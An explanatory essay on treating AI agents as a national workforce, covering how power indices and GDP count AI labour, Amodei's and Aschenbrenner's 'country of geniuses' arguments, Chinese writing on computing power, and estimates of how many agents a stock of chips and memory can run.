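# AI systems as national power: data-centre capacity, access to compute and competition between states

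## What an AI workforce is and how national power is measured

An AI workforce is all the AI agents that a given stock of computer chips can run at once, treated as a supply of labour. National power is a state's ability to get what it wants from other states. The two ideas had little connection until AI agents began doing some of the work of programmers, analysts and researchers. A country's strength has always depended partly on its skilled people, and a country with many data centres may now have something like an additional population of them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anyone ranking states by power would then want to count that population, but scholars designed the existing rankings around people, steel and money, so an AI workforce fits into them badly.

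### From chip to worker

A data centre is a building that holds thousands of computers, together with the electricity supply and cooling they need. AI data centres contain AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. The industry calls the capacity of these chips compute. Since one type of chip may be many times as fast as another, analysts usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the capacity of one H100, a chip released in 2022 by Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. According to *AI chips*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's own type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. These had a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per TPU.

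Chips need a trained model before they can do the work of an AI workforce. A company trains a model by running a very large computation over text and other data, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output is useful. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without training it again. To run the model, a process called inference, the operator loads the weights into the memory of a group of chips and sends in a request. The chips then compute the reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. For each new token, the chips have to read a large part of the weights again, so the fast memory mounted beside the chip (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) often limits output before the chip's arithmetic does.

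An AI model can do much more work once it becomes an agent, which happens when an operator connects it to software tools and lets it continue over many steps. For example, a firm might use an agent to find out why its payroll program pays some people twice. The model writes a command to search the program's code, and ordinary software executes the command and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next command, perhaps a correction and after that a test, and continues until the test succeeds or the budget runs out. Each agent is loosely a running copy of the model, but many agents can share one set of weights in memory. Each also needs memory for the record of its own task so far.

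A second AI agent costs far less than the first because the operator needs only free memory and electricity to run it. If the chips are available, starting a thousand agents is about as easy as starting one. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. Counting only H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity, understates how fast the supply of AI labour is growing. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year when computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

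### Counting power

National power can be measured by outcomes or by resources. Outcomes, such as who won a war or gave way in a trade dispute, are closest to what the word "power" means, but they are known only afterwards, and it is hard to separate the effect of power from luck and from how much each side cared. The United States, for example, had far more of nearly everything than North Vietnam and still withdrew. Resources such as population, money, factories and weapons can be counted in advance and are much easier to compare across countries, but a state has to turn them into economic output or military force it can use before they give it influence. This is called conversion, and states differ enormously in how well they do it. China, for example, lost the First Opium War to Britain despite having more than ten times Britain's population in 1840.

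The best-known count of resources is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. J. David Singer and other political scientists developed it from the 1960s for the Correlates of War Project, which collects data on states and wars since 1816. The project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) defines power as "the ability of a nation to exercise and resist influence" and treats material capabilities as one source of power. The index's six components are total population and urban population, which represent demographic weight; iron and steel production and energy consumption, which represent industry; and military personnel and military expenditure, which represent armed strength.

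For each component, the project divides each state's figure by the total for all states that year to get the state's share. The state's score is the plain average of its six shares, so a state that possessed everything would score 1. In the manual's example, shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 produce a score of 0.031. For 2007 the index gives China 0.199, the United States 0.142, India 0.073 and Japan 0.043, so population weighs heavily in it. The project's researchers wanted to capture what scholars agree are the main components of capability, rather than build the best predictor of success in diplomacy or war. They left out political institutions and the competence of officials, reasoning that these affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities.

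Many people measure national power by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, rather than by an index. Whether the United States or China ranks higher then depends on which prices are used. The International Monetary Fund projected American GDP of $30,507 billion and Chinese GDP of $19,232 billion for 2025 at market exchange rates, a ratio of 1.59 to 1 (Statistics Times, 2025). When adjusted for China's lower prices, Chinese GDP is larger than American GDP, and has been since 2014.

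Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), objects to all such gross figures. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, policed and defended, and a state can use only what remains against a rival. Beckley calls this remainder net resources. Nobody publishes a full balance sheet of a nation's assets and liabilities, so he approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. The 2025 projections put GDP per head at roughly $90,000 in the United States, which has about 340 million people, and $13,600 in China, which has about 1.41 billion. Multiplying each figure by the country's GDP raises the American lead from 1.59 to 1 in GDP alone to about ten to one.

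Measures of national power disagree widely even before AI agents are counted. China was already ahead of the United States in 2007 on one respectable measure, but the United States is still ahead by a factor of ten on another. That second measure multiplies by income per head as a rough way to subtract liabilities, and the result depends heavily on the exchange rate used, so the factor of ten deserves no more trust than the other results.

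### What happens when an AI workforce is added

AI agents add almost nothing to the capability index. They are not residents, so neither population figure changes. Steel production rises by, at most, the steel used in the buildings that house them. The project counts troops as military personnel only if they are under the command of the national government, intended for use against foreign adversaries and ready for combat on 1 January. It excludes even the American reserves, and an agent in a private company's data centre does not qualify. If an army buys AI services, its expenditure rises only by the price it paid.

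That leaves energy, since data centres use a lot of electricity. If a state accounted for 15 per cent of the world's energy consumption, and an enormous programme of data-centre building raised its consumption by a tenth, its share would rise to about 16.3 per cent. Because energy is one of six components, the state's score would rise by 0.002. Aluminium smelters that used the same amount of electricity would have the same effect. Better chips, which do more work with less energy, would lower the score. The current edition, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, stops at 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The project has no indicators specific to AI because it chose ones that keep roughly the same meaning from 1816 onwards.

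GDP is a better measure, but it counts AI capacity only once that capacity is converted into output. Building a data centre counts as investment, and the agents' work counts when somebody pays for it or sells what it helped to make. Idle chips add nothing, however many agents they could run. Even busy agents may add nothing at first. If a firm gives an agent a job it used to pay a contractor to do, and the firm's sales stay the same, the contractor's lost income becomes profit for the firm and revenue for the AI supplier. GDP rises when the contractor or the agent produces something extra.

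Falling prices also make it harder to measure an AI workforce by what a country spends on it. Epoch AI found that, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold per year. At that rate, a country could get several times as much work from its AI workforce as the year before while spending less. Statisticians could in principle adjust prices for quality, as they have long tried to do for computers, but they would have to decide, for example, how much better one model's legal memo is than another's.

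Part of the AI industry's income is also missing from American GDP for a reason unrelated to what agents produce. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) reports that American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to roughly $400 billion a year, but has hardly shown up in measured growth. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and statisticians compute GDP as domestic spending plus exports minus imports. This is the usual explanation, but the report shows that it accounts for only part of the discrepancy. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but contractors in Taiwan and elsewhere make them. In the report's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it, still abroad, to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data-centre owner then buys it, inside a finished server, for $50,000.

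Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in that transaction. US statisticians record $50,000 of domestic spending and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the transaction adds nothing to measured US GDP. They should also add Nvidia's $30,000 as an export, but they do not, because no chip left the United States and no foreign firm paid for a licence. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave the $30,000 out of Taiwan's GDP, so no country's GDP includes it.

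Epoch AI estimates that this has lowered measured American growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points. The official growth rate for the latest quarter was 1.5 per cent. The mechanism looks well supported, because the researchers checked every category where the money could have gone, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, confirmed that it lacks the data to record such sales. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate uses Nvidia's American operating profit as a proxy. The warning that the gap could approach two percentage points by the end of 2028 assumes that Nvidia's profits will keep growing exponentially until then.

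The error is small for a comparison of national power. Nvidia made around $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, about 0.4 per cent of the American economy, which is too little to change any ranking of states. The error matters more to anyone who sees sluggish growth figures and concludes that AI is adding nothing. Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's earnings, but it has errors of its own and was 0.9 per cent below GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The missing money is also profit from designing chips, which Nvidia can earn whether a chip ends up in Texas or Abu Dhabi, so it is a poor guide to which country has the AI workforce.

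Beckley's measure, GDP times GDP per head, gives the oddest result because AI workers add to GDP without adding to population. The measure equals GDP squared divided by population. A country that raises its output by 20 per cent by having 20 per cent more people, each as productive as before, raises its score by 20 per cent, but the same extra output from AI agents would raise it by 44 per cent. The formula implies that AI workers produce output without consuming any, which is partly true. But chips wear out or become obsolete within years, and a measure of net resources should deduct the cost of replacing them. GDP is a gross figure, so it leaves that cost in.

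### How AI workers differ from people

Treating agents as extra people is useful up to a point, but the most obvious difference is that agents can be copied. A human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the next one has to learn everything again. A company that has trained one competent model can run as many copies as its chips allow, and by Epoch AI's count the world's new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. But a million agents with the same weights have the same blind spots. Somebody also has to divide the work among them and combine the results. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that this coordination could hold back research even with millions of automated researchers.

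An AI workforce is harder to assign to a country than a human population, which mostly stays where it is and can be counted in a census. Companies rent out AI agents by the hour or by the token, so agents running in a Virginia data centre can work for a bank in Frankfurt in the morning and a ministry in Jakarta in the afternoon. The chips can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and do work that benefits a third, and it is not obvious which country should get the credit in a table of national power. The workforce can also move. Chips travel slowly and visibly by ship or aircraft, but a model's weights are a file, and a thief with access to the right server can copy them while the original keeps running.

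An owner can stop AI agents when he has no use for them and restart them later. Unlike human workers, they need no support while idle and no retraining when they restart, though the owner still pays for the chips, which lose value whether or not anyone uses them. A regulator can also stop the agents, as can a foreign supplier that withdraws a licence or an enemy that destroys a substation. Human workers would lose power too if a substation were destroyed, but they would still be there the next day.

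A large population is also a market, and governments bargain with access to it. AI agents use electricity and chips but buy nothing for themselves, so a country that doubled its AI workforce would gain no new customers to offer its trading partners. Agents need no schools or pensions, but they also earn no wages to tax, so the government would have to collect from the firms that own or employ them. They also do not vote. Governments have often had to grant rights to the people whose taxes and military service they needed, whereas a government that drew its revenue from data centres would need to negotiate mainly with the companies that run them.

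## The claim that AI systems would become a nation's main source of power

Dario Amodei has argued in three essays that AI workforces will matter to states, and his claim has grown stronger each time. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to sum up his definition of "powerful AI". He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote employee does and to work alone for days or weeks. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The chips used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Most of the essay was about disease and poverty. It also advised a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, but Amodei called this only his "current guess".

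Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) compares AI systems to a new country of 50 million people, as a national security adviser might see it in about 2027. Each member of this population is far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and the country takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. If one state's military owned and controlled all of these systems, and no other state had anything similar, Amodei thinks a war would resemble one between humans and mice. The leading state might also use its AI to design the next generation of AI, so that its lead kept growing.

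Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) states that if AI becomes such a country of geniuses, "or anything remotely close to it", it is "likely to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". The country's population is now 100 million. Ten million geniuses could work on each of military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, which would leave half for everything else. A nation three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

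The two populations are illustrations, and Amodei does not derive either from a count of chips. His division of the 100 million also fits badly with his earlier reasoning. In 2024 he proposed asking how much one more unit of intelligence adds to a task, and gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring pilots. Ten million geniuses in drone manufacture would likewise soon run short of motors, explosives and factory space, and it is hard to see what the second million military strategists would add to the first. The comparison between Marines and swordsmen is bolder, because about five centuries separate them. Three years of AI progress would have to match about five centuries of ordinary military progress, and the leader would have to build the new weapons as well as design them.

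Amodei has an interest in the claim because Anthropic sells AI models, and he wants it to supply the intelligence and defence agencies of democracies. The claim makes such models sound enormously valuable, and the export controls he favours would hold back Chinese competitors. Quartz described his January warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". But he also lists AI companies among those who might abuse AI to seize power, and he wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. His interest is a good reason to check each step of the argument instead of accepting it on his authority.

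### The argument in five premises

Amodei does not set his argument out in steps, but it needs five premises, and different evidence would count against each.

1. AI can do most cognitive work, meaning work that a person does by thinking, reading, writing or using a computer. This would be false if agents went on needing people for some stubborn part of most jobs, because output would then depend on how many of those people a country had. High marks in examinations cannot settle the question. It would be more telling if firms completed whole projects with a small fraction of their former skilled staff.

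2. Compute sets the number of AI workers, so a state with twice the chips can run about twice as many. The premise fails if something else runs out sooner, such as electricity or access to the best model weights. It also fails if one country's software is so much better that it can match a rival with ten times the chips.

3. Compute stays concentrated in a few states. If it spread evenly, AI might make every country richer and leave their ranking much as it was. Cheap chips could refute this premise, and so could good models that run on hardware any middling state can afford. Even if the premise is true, two rivals with large fleets of chips might simply balance each other.

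4. Cognitive labour converts into economic and military strength. Suppose a state had several times its rival's AI workforce for some years and still did not outproduce or outfight it by more than its other resources would explain. That would be strong evidence against conversion, but it would arrive late, after governments had already spent the money.

5. The state can direct the work. The premise is false if companies can refuse a government's orders, if foreign customers get the same service as the national army, or if the agents do not reliably do what anyone tells them. Amodei's comparison with mice takes this premise for granted, since it begins with a military that already owns and controls the geniuses.

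The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true together only about a third of the time. The premises are not really independent, and each can be partly true, so the figure only illustrates why the conclusion can be doubtful even when every step sounds likely. Partly true premises would still support a weaker claim, that an AI workforce could be a valuable resource, like oil or a good university system. But it might not outweigh a state's population, territory, factories and nuclear weapons, as it would have to do to be "dominant", the word Amodei uses.

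### American and Chinese versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, published a more detailed version in June 2024, four months before Amodei's first essay. In his *From AGI to Superintelligence*, AI workers begin by doing AI research. He expected the world to have tens of millions of A100-equivalents in 2027 (the A100 is the chip Nvidia sold before the H100). Renting one cost about $1 an hour, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from a leading model, so the chips could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate, a trillion tokens an hour is equivalent to about 170 million people thinking day and night. Aschenbrenner's estimate was "perhaps 100 million", with some chips kept back for experiments.

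Such a conversion proves little, as a Chinese figure shows. According to the *Guiyang Daily* (贵阳日报) article *织就算力一张网* (2026), on China's national computing network, the country's token use passed 140 trillion a day in March 2026, over a thousand times the level two years earlier. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals about 970 million people thinking around the clock, more than China employs. Nobody supposes that the Chinese economy has gained a second workforce of that size. Much of the total is probably text that models only read, or short answers to easy questions. A token counts as labour only if it is as useful as a skilled person's thought, which depends on the first premise and cannot be calculated from the number of chips.

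Aschenbrenner expected the automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less, which would produce superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. He conceded that they would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, that the last part of a job may be the hardest to automate, and that ideas get harder to find. He argued that, even so, a millionfold increase in research effort need only make progress ten times faster. The tenfold figure is a guess, because nobody has run a research effort of that size. If it is too high, AI workers would still be useful, but the leader's advantage would not grow faster and faster.

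Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the military effect of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a three-year lead would be worth at least 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap in the Gulf War. Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen implies a gap more than ten times as wide for the same three years, which suggests that these comparisons are very imprecise. The Gulf War comparison is easier to defend, though the coalition had already built its weapons and trained crews to use them. Aschenbrenner also has an interest,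 as he mentions in a profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) that he recently founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual tasks people can.

The White House makes a milder version of this claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, asks whether AI will separate leading economies from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did. The Council leaves AGI mostly outside its analysis and collects estimates that AI could raise GDP by between 1 and more than 45 per cent. It also praises the administration for pursuing "global dominance through technology exports", since it thinks the United States gains influence when foreigners buy American AI. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is mainly an instrument of trade policy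 and thinks the country gains most from having an AI workforce that its adversaries lack. The report is also a political document and ends with a review of what President Trump has done to keep America ahead.

Chinese writers usually discuss *suanli* (算力), or computing power, and seldom describe it as a population of workers. Lu Kai and Dou Yong (卢凯 and 窦勇, 2022), writing in the newspaper *Hunan Daily*, called it an important foundation of the national economy and a new focus of the world's scientific and technological competition. In the study *我国算力服务体系构建及路径研究* (2023), Chen Xiaohong (陈晓红), Xu Guanying (许冠英) and colleagues call computing services a key factor in China's core competitiveness. The strongest wording is in *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It describes the computing-power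 economy as a strategic fulcrum for reshaping national competitive advantage. This is close to equating computing power with national power, but the report emphasises productivity and growth, and adds that China's computing-power economy is still at an early stage.

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* put the country's total at 135 exaflops, or 135 billion billion calculations a second, and compared it with other countries' totals. The Correlates of War Project's index does not include computing power. CAICT's count includes idle servers, however, which can make up much of a total. An executive at one of the national network's main sites told the *Guiyang Daily* that sharing work between centres had raised use of the network's capacity from under 50 per cent to full. If he is right, China roughly doubled the work it got from those machines without adding chips.

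*数智时代算力经济全球化的资本逻辑及其极化效应*, a Chinese scholarly article in Marxist terms, argues that the United States dominates the computing economy by controlling key links in the industry, so that "computing-power wealth" builds up in some countries and "computing-power poverty" in others. Chinese official writing also gives more attention than Amodei does to turning computing power into productivity, as in Economic Daily's *Computing Power Turns into Productivity Only When Rooted in Industry* (2025). These sources are better evidence of what Chinese institutions want to build than of what computing power will do for them. Lu and Dou, for example, were urging Hunan province to make more of its own computing resources.

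### Whether intelligence in a data centre is power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of a country of geniuses. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. A very capable model in a data centre therefore has little power until people connect it to important systems and let it act.

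Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Companies first have to turn a new AI method into products that work reliably. Workers then have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they operate. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they put them into buildings designed for steam engines. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the factories around the motors and changed how they trained and managed workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, users and regulators have good reason to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so they still consider it important. If they are right, AI labour will add to national strength only slowly, and a country that is good at adopting AI may gain more than one that merely has more chips.

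Amodei had anticipated much of this in 2024. He listed limits on intelligence, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits. He argued that these limits restrict it tightly at first, but that it gradually finds ways around them, for example by inventing a laboratory method to replace a slow animal experiment. He pointed to CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. More good researchers might well have shortened that delay. But a discovery is only the first step towards a medicine, and Amodei reports in his 2026 essay that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. He warns that AI will overload the regulators unless governments reform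 them, and so largely concedes Narayanan and Kapoor's point about institutions.

In reply, Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may keep people working as lawyers and doctors long after AI could replace them, but he thinks competition between states might force governments to remove such barriers in military production. This is plausible, since governments at war have often set aside rules they thought essential in peacetime. But competition does less to shorten the time needed to build a factory or test a new weapon.

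A third answer to the objection about bottlenecks, from a writer in Small Wars Journal, is that critics also raised it when Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, and the essay's predicted timelines have so far proved "remarkably accurate". Dubach reviews those forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Accurate predictions about chips and electricity support the premises about the supply of AI labour, but they are little evidence of how quickly armies and industries can use that labour, which is the point Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

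The speed of conversion also determines how much advantage a three-year lead gives. If AI labour can transform an army within two years, the leader finishes at least a year before its rival begins. If the transformation takes twenty years, the leader is only about a seventh of the way through when its rival begins.

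## How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

The premise that compute sets the number of AI workers is the easiest of the five to put into figures, because it comes down to one division:

AI workers = tokens the chips produce per day ÷ tokens the model needs for one human day of work

The number of tokens a stock of chips can produce depends mainly on the hardware. How many tokens are needed depends on the job and on how wordy the model is when doing it, and this is the source of much of the disagreement between published estimates.

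### OpenAI's chips in 2025

Epoch AI did this division in October 2025 for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose leading model was then GPT-5. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents. About 44 per cent, or 480,000, ran models for users, and the rest trained new models or ran experiments. At full speed, 480,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations (single multiplications or additions) a day. Chips that serve a model spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5 to 30 per cent of full speed, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day.

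To produce one token, a model performs about two operations for each weight it uses. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token. If so, each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations, and OpenAI's chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

The researchers then estimated the same quantity from customer use. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day and took Google's reported total of about 35 trillion as some support for it. That support is weak because, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) later pointed out, Google's totals very likely include the text its models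 read as well as the text they write.

Epoch AI first estimated a human worker's output from the speed of thought, which it put at 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is as useful as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also made an estimate using software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on work that people have also been timed doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would then equal that of only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

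Neither exchange rate suits all work. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill, but it uses many tokens to debug a program. Epoch AI combined the two rates and published a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That interval runs from the workforce of a large city to well above that of the United States. These workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

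OpenAI had a small part of the world's chips, whose total passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all of them ran GPT-5 as OpenAI's 480,000 did, the median estimate would rise to about 220 million workers, and the interval would stretch from 12 million to over 9 billion. A government could not tell from so wide an interval whether AI would be a useful supplement to its labour force or a workforce as large as the world's population.

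### Brains and earlier estimates

An older method divides the chips' capacity by the number of operations a human brain performs each second, commonly put at 10¹⁵, without counting tokens. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would then match only about 100,000 brains thinking day and night, or about 350,000 thinking eight hours a day.

The two methods disagree because they use very different figures for the computation behind each token of thought. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about eight tokens a second, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses more than 10¹⁴ on each token. That is 200 to 1,200 times as many as Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5. A human token may contain much more thought, or computers may need fewer operations than brains to handle language. Nobody knows how many arithmetic operations match a second of brain activity, and if the usual figure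 is ten times too high, the brain-based estimate of the number of workers is ten times too low. The token method at least uses measurable quantities.

Several earlier writers estimated how many copies of a model could run on the chips that trained it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. His colleague Tom Davidson did a similar calculation for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, the chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, they could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

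The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, projects that at the end of 2027 one leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent model on 6 per cent of its compute, each at 50 times human thinking speed. These copies would be more useful than 50 million people on a problem whose steps have to follow one another, because each copy could do a year's thinking in about a week. They would be less useful than 50 million people if they had to wait for a laboratory or a customer.

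The estimates also assume different speeds of human thought. AI 2027's figures imply 600 words a minute, Epoch AI used 380, and Aschenbrenner used 100 tokens, or about 75 words. This difference alone can change the number of workers eightfold. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to produce a trillion tokens an hour in 2027, which would equal 170 million people thinking around the clock at his speed, but about 34 million at Epoch AI's.

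### Why memory sets the limit

By October 2026 Epoch AI had a new estimate, based on chip memory instead of arithmetic capacity. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) worked out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips could be equipped with the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

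Memory limits the size of an AI workforce at two points, and the first is chip manufacturing. An AI chip needs a processor made by the most advanced methods, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. Manufacturers could make more AI processors by making fewer for phones and laptops. But there is hardly any high-bandwidth memory left to divert from other uses, so increasing its supply requires new factories.

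The other limit is how fast the chips can fetch data from memory as they run a model. The model handles a request in two stages. It first reads all of the input tokens together and stores its intermediate results in the KV cache, a working record of the text so far. This stage keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. The model then writes its reply, and for each token the chips have to fetch both the weights and the cache, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

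Epoch AI calculated how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A rack with only one user would therefore write at most about 1,150 tokens a second. But the chips can use each reading of the weights to write the next token for many users at once. Each extra user adds only the time to read that user's cache, which is about 0.0005 milliseconds if the text is around 8,500 tokens long. Writing one token for each of 870 users takes 1.3 milliseconds, so the rack writes about 670,000 tokens a second in total. Real racks are slower, and the estimate fell to about 400,000 tokens a second when Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 measured runs.

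An operator therefore gets the most work from a rack by serving many users at once, and the number it can serve depends on how long a text each user needs. Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 per cent of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Dividing Epoch's totals by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed it thought users would accept, gives the number of agents the chips could run.

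| Tokens read for each 1,000 written | Total output, tokens per second | Agents at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips and model can thus support between 14 million and 570 million agents. The lowest figure is probably too low for real agents, because Epoch AI assumed that the chips process the whole input again for every reply. Agents usually keep earlier input in memory and reuse it. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 per cent of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, came from such stored text. Storing the input saves computation but takes up memory while the agent works.

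Agents' records are also long. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test that replays real programming sessions on a large Chinese open model. The median input was 88,000 tokens, and one in ten was longer than 272,000. An agent's record grows as it works, and every token takes up memory that another agent could have used.

Comparing two Nvidia chips gives a rough idea of how much extra memory can increase output. The GB300 has 50 per cent more memory than the GB200 but reads it at the same speed. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 generated up to 2.83 times as many tokens per chip when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, because its larger memory allowed the model to be spread over the rack more efficiently. The GB300 is also about 50 per cent faster at low-precision arithmetic, which may explain part of the gain but could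 hardly explain all of it. The 2.83 figure is the best result at any reply speed.

### From agents to workers

Epoch AI's range of 33 to 171 million agents comes from this calculation and assumes that they all run the most advanced models. Li and Bye estimated that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs much less compute per agent. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

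Both results depend on how many agents a chip can run, and published figures for that differ a lot. In Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported by Wccftech, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents and each H200, an older chip, ran 1.4. If 57.5 is the right figure for the GB300, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and each of those chips could run between one and five agents on a leading model. But Nvidia sells the chips, and its test is fairly undemanding. The requests average about 27,000 tokens, according to Nvidia, less than a third of the median in SemiAnalysis' replayed sessions. At that median length, a chip would run far fewer agents, and the 1.9 billion figure would fall accordingly.

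An agent in these estimates is one session of a model that runs without stopping. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one agent works as many hours as 4.2 employees. Li and Bye therefore convert their range into 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the 1.9 billion cheaper agents into 8 billion. The United States has 342 million people, of whom about 100 million do knowledge work. The earlier estimate of 7 million for OpenAI is already a number of workers, so multiplying it by 4.2 would count the extra hours twice.

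An agent may do more or less work in an hour than a person does. At 35 tokens a second, an agent that needs 100,000 tokens for a one-hour software task would finish it in 48 minutes, but one that needs a million would take nearly eight hours. If agents used as many tokens as GPT-5, the bottom of Li and Bye's range would be equivalent to between 18 million and 175 million software workers instead of 140 million. A newer model might need fewer tokens, and many services run faster than 35 tokens a second. Counting hours doesn't capture these differences or the quality of the work.

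Not every agent will have work at all hours. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) distinguishes a true digital employee, which can work on a loosely described assignment until it is finished, from a tool that spends most of its time waiting for a person's next command. The operator can give a waiting agent's share of a chip to another user, so the capacity is not wasted, but people still have to give instructions fast enough to keep tens of millions of agents busy.

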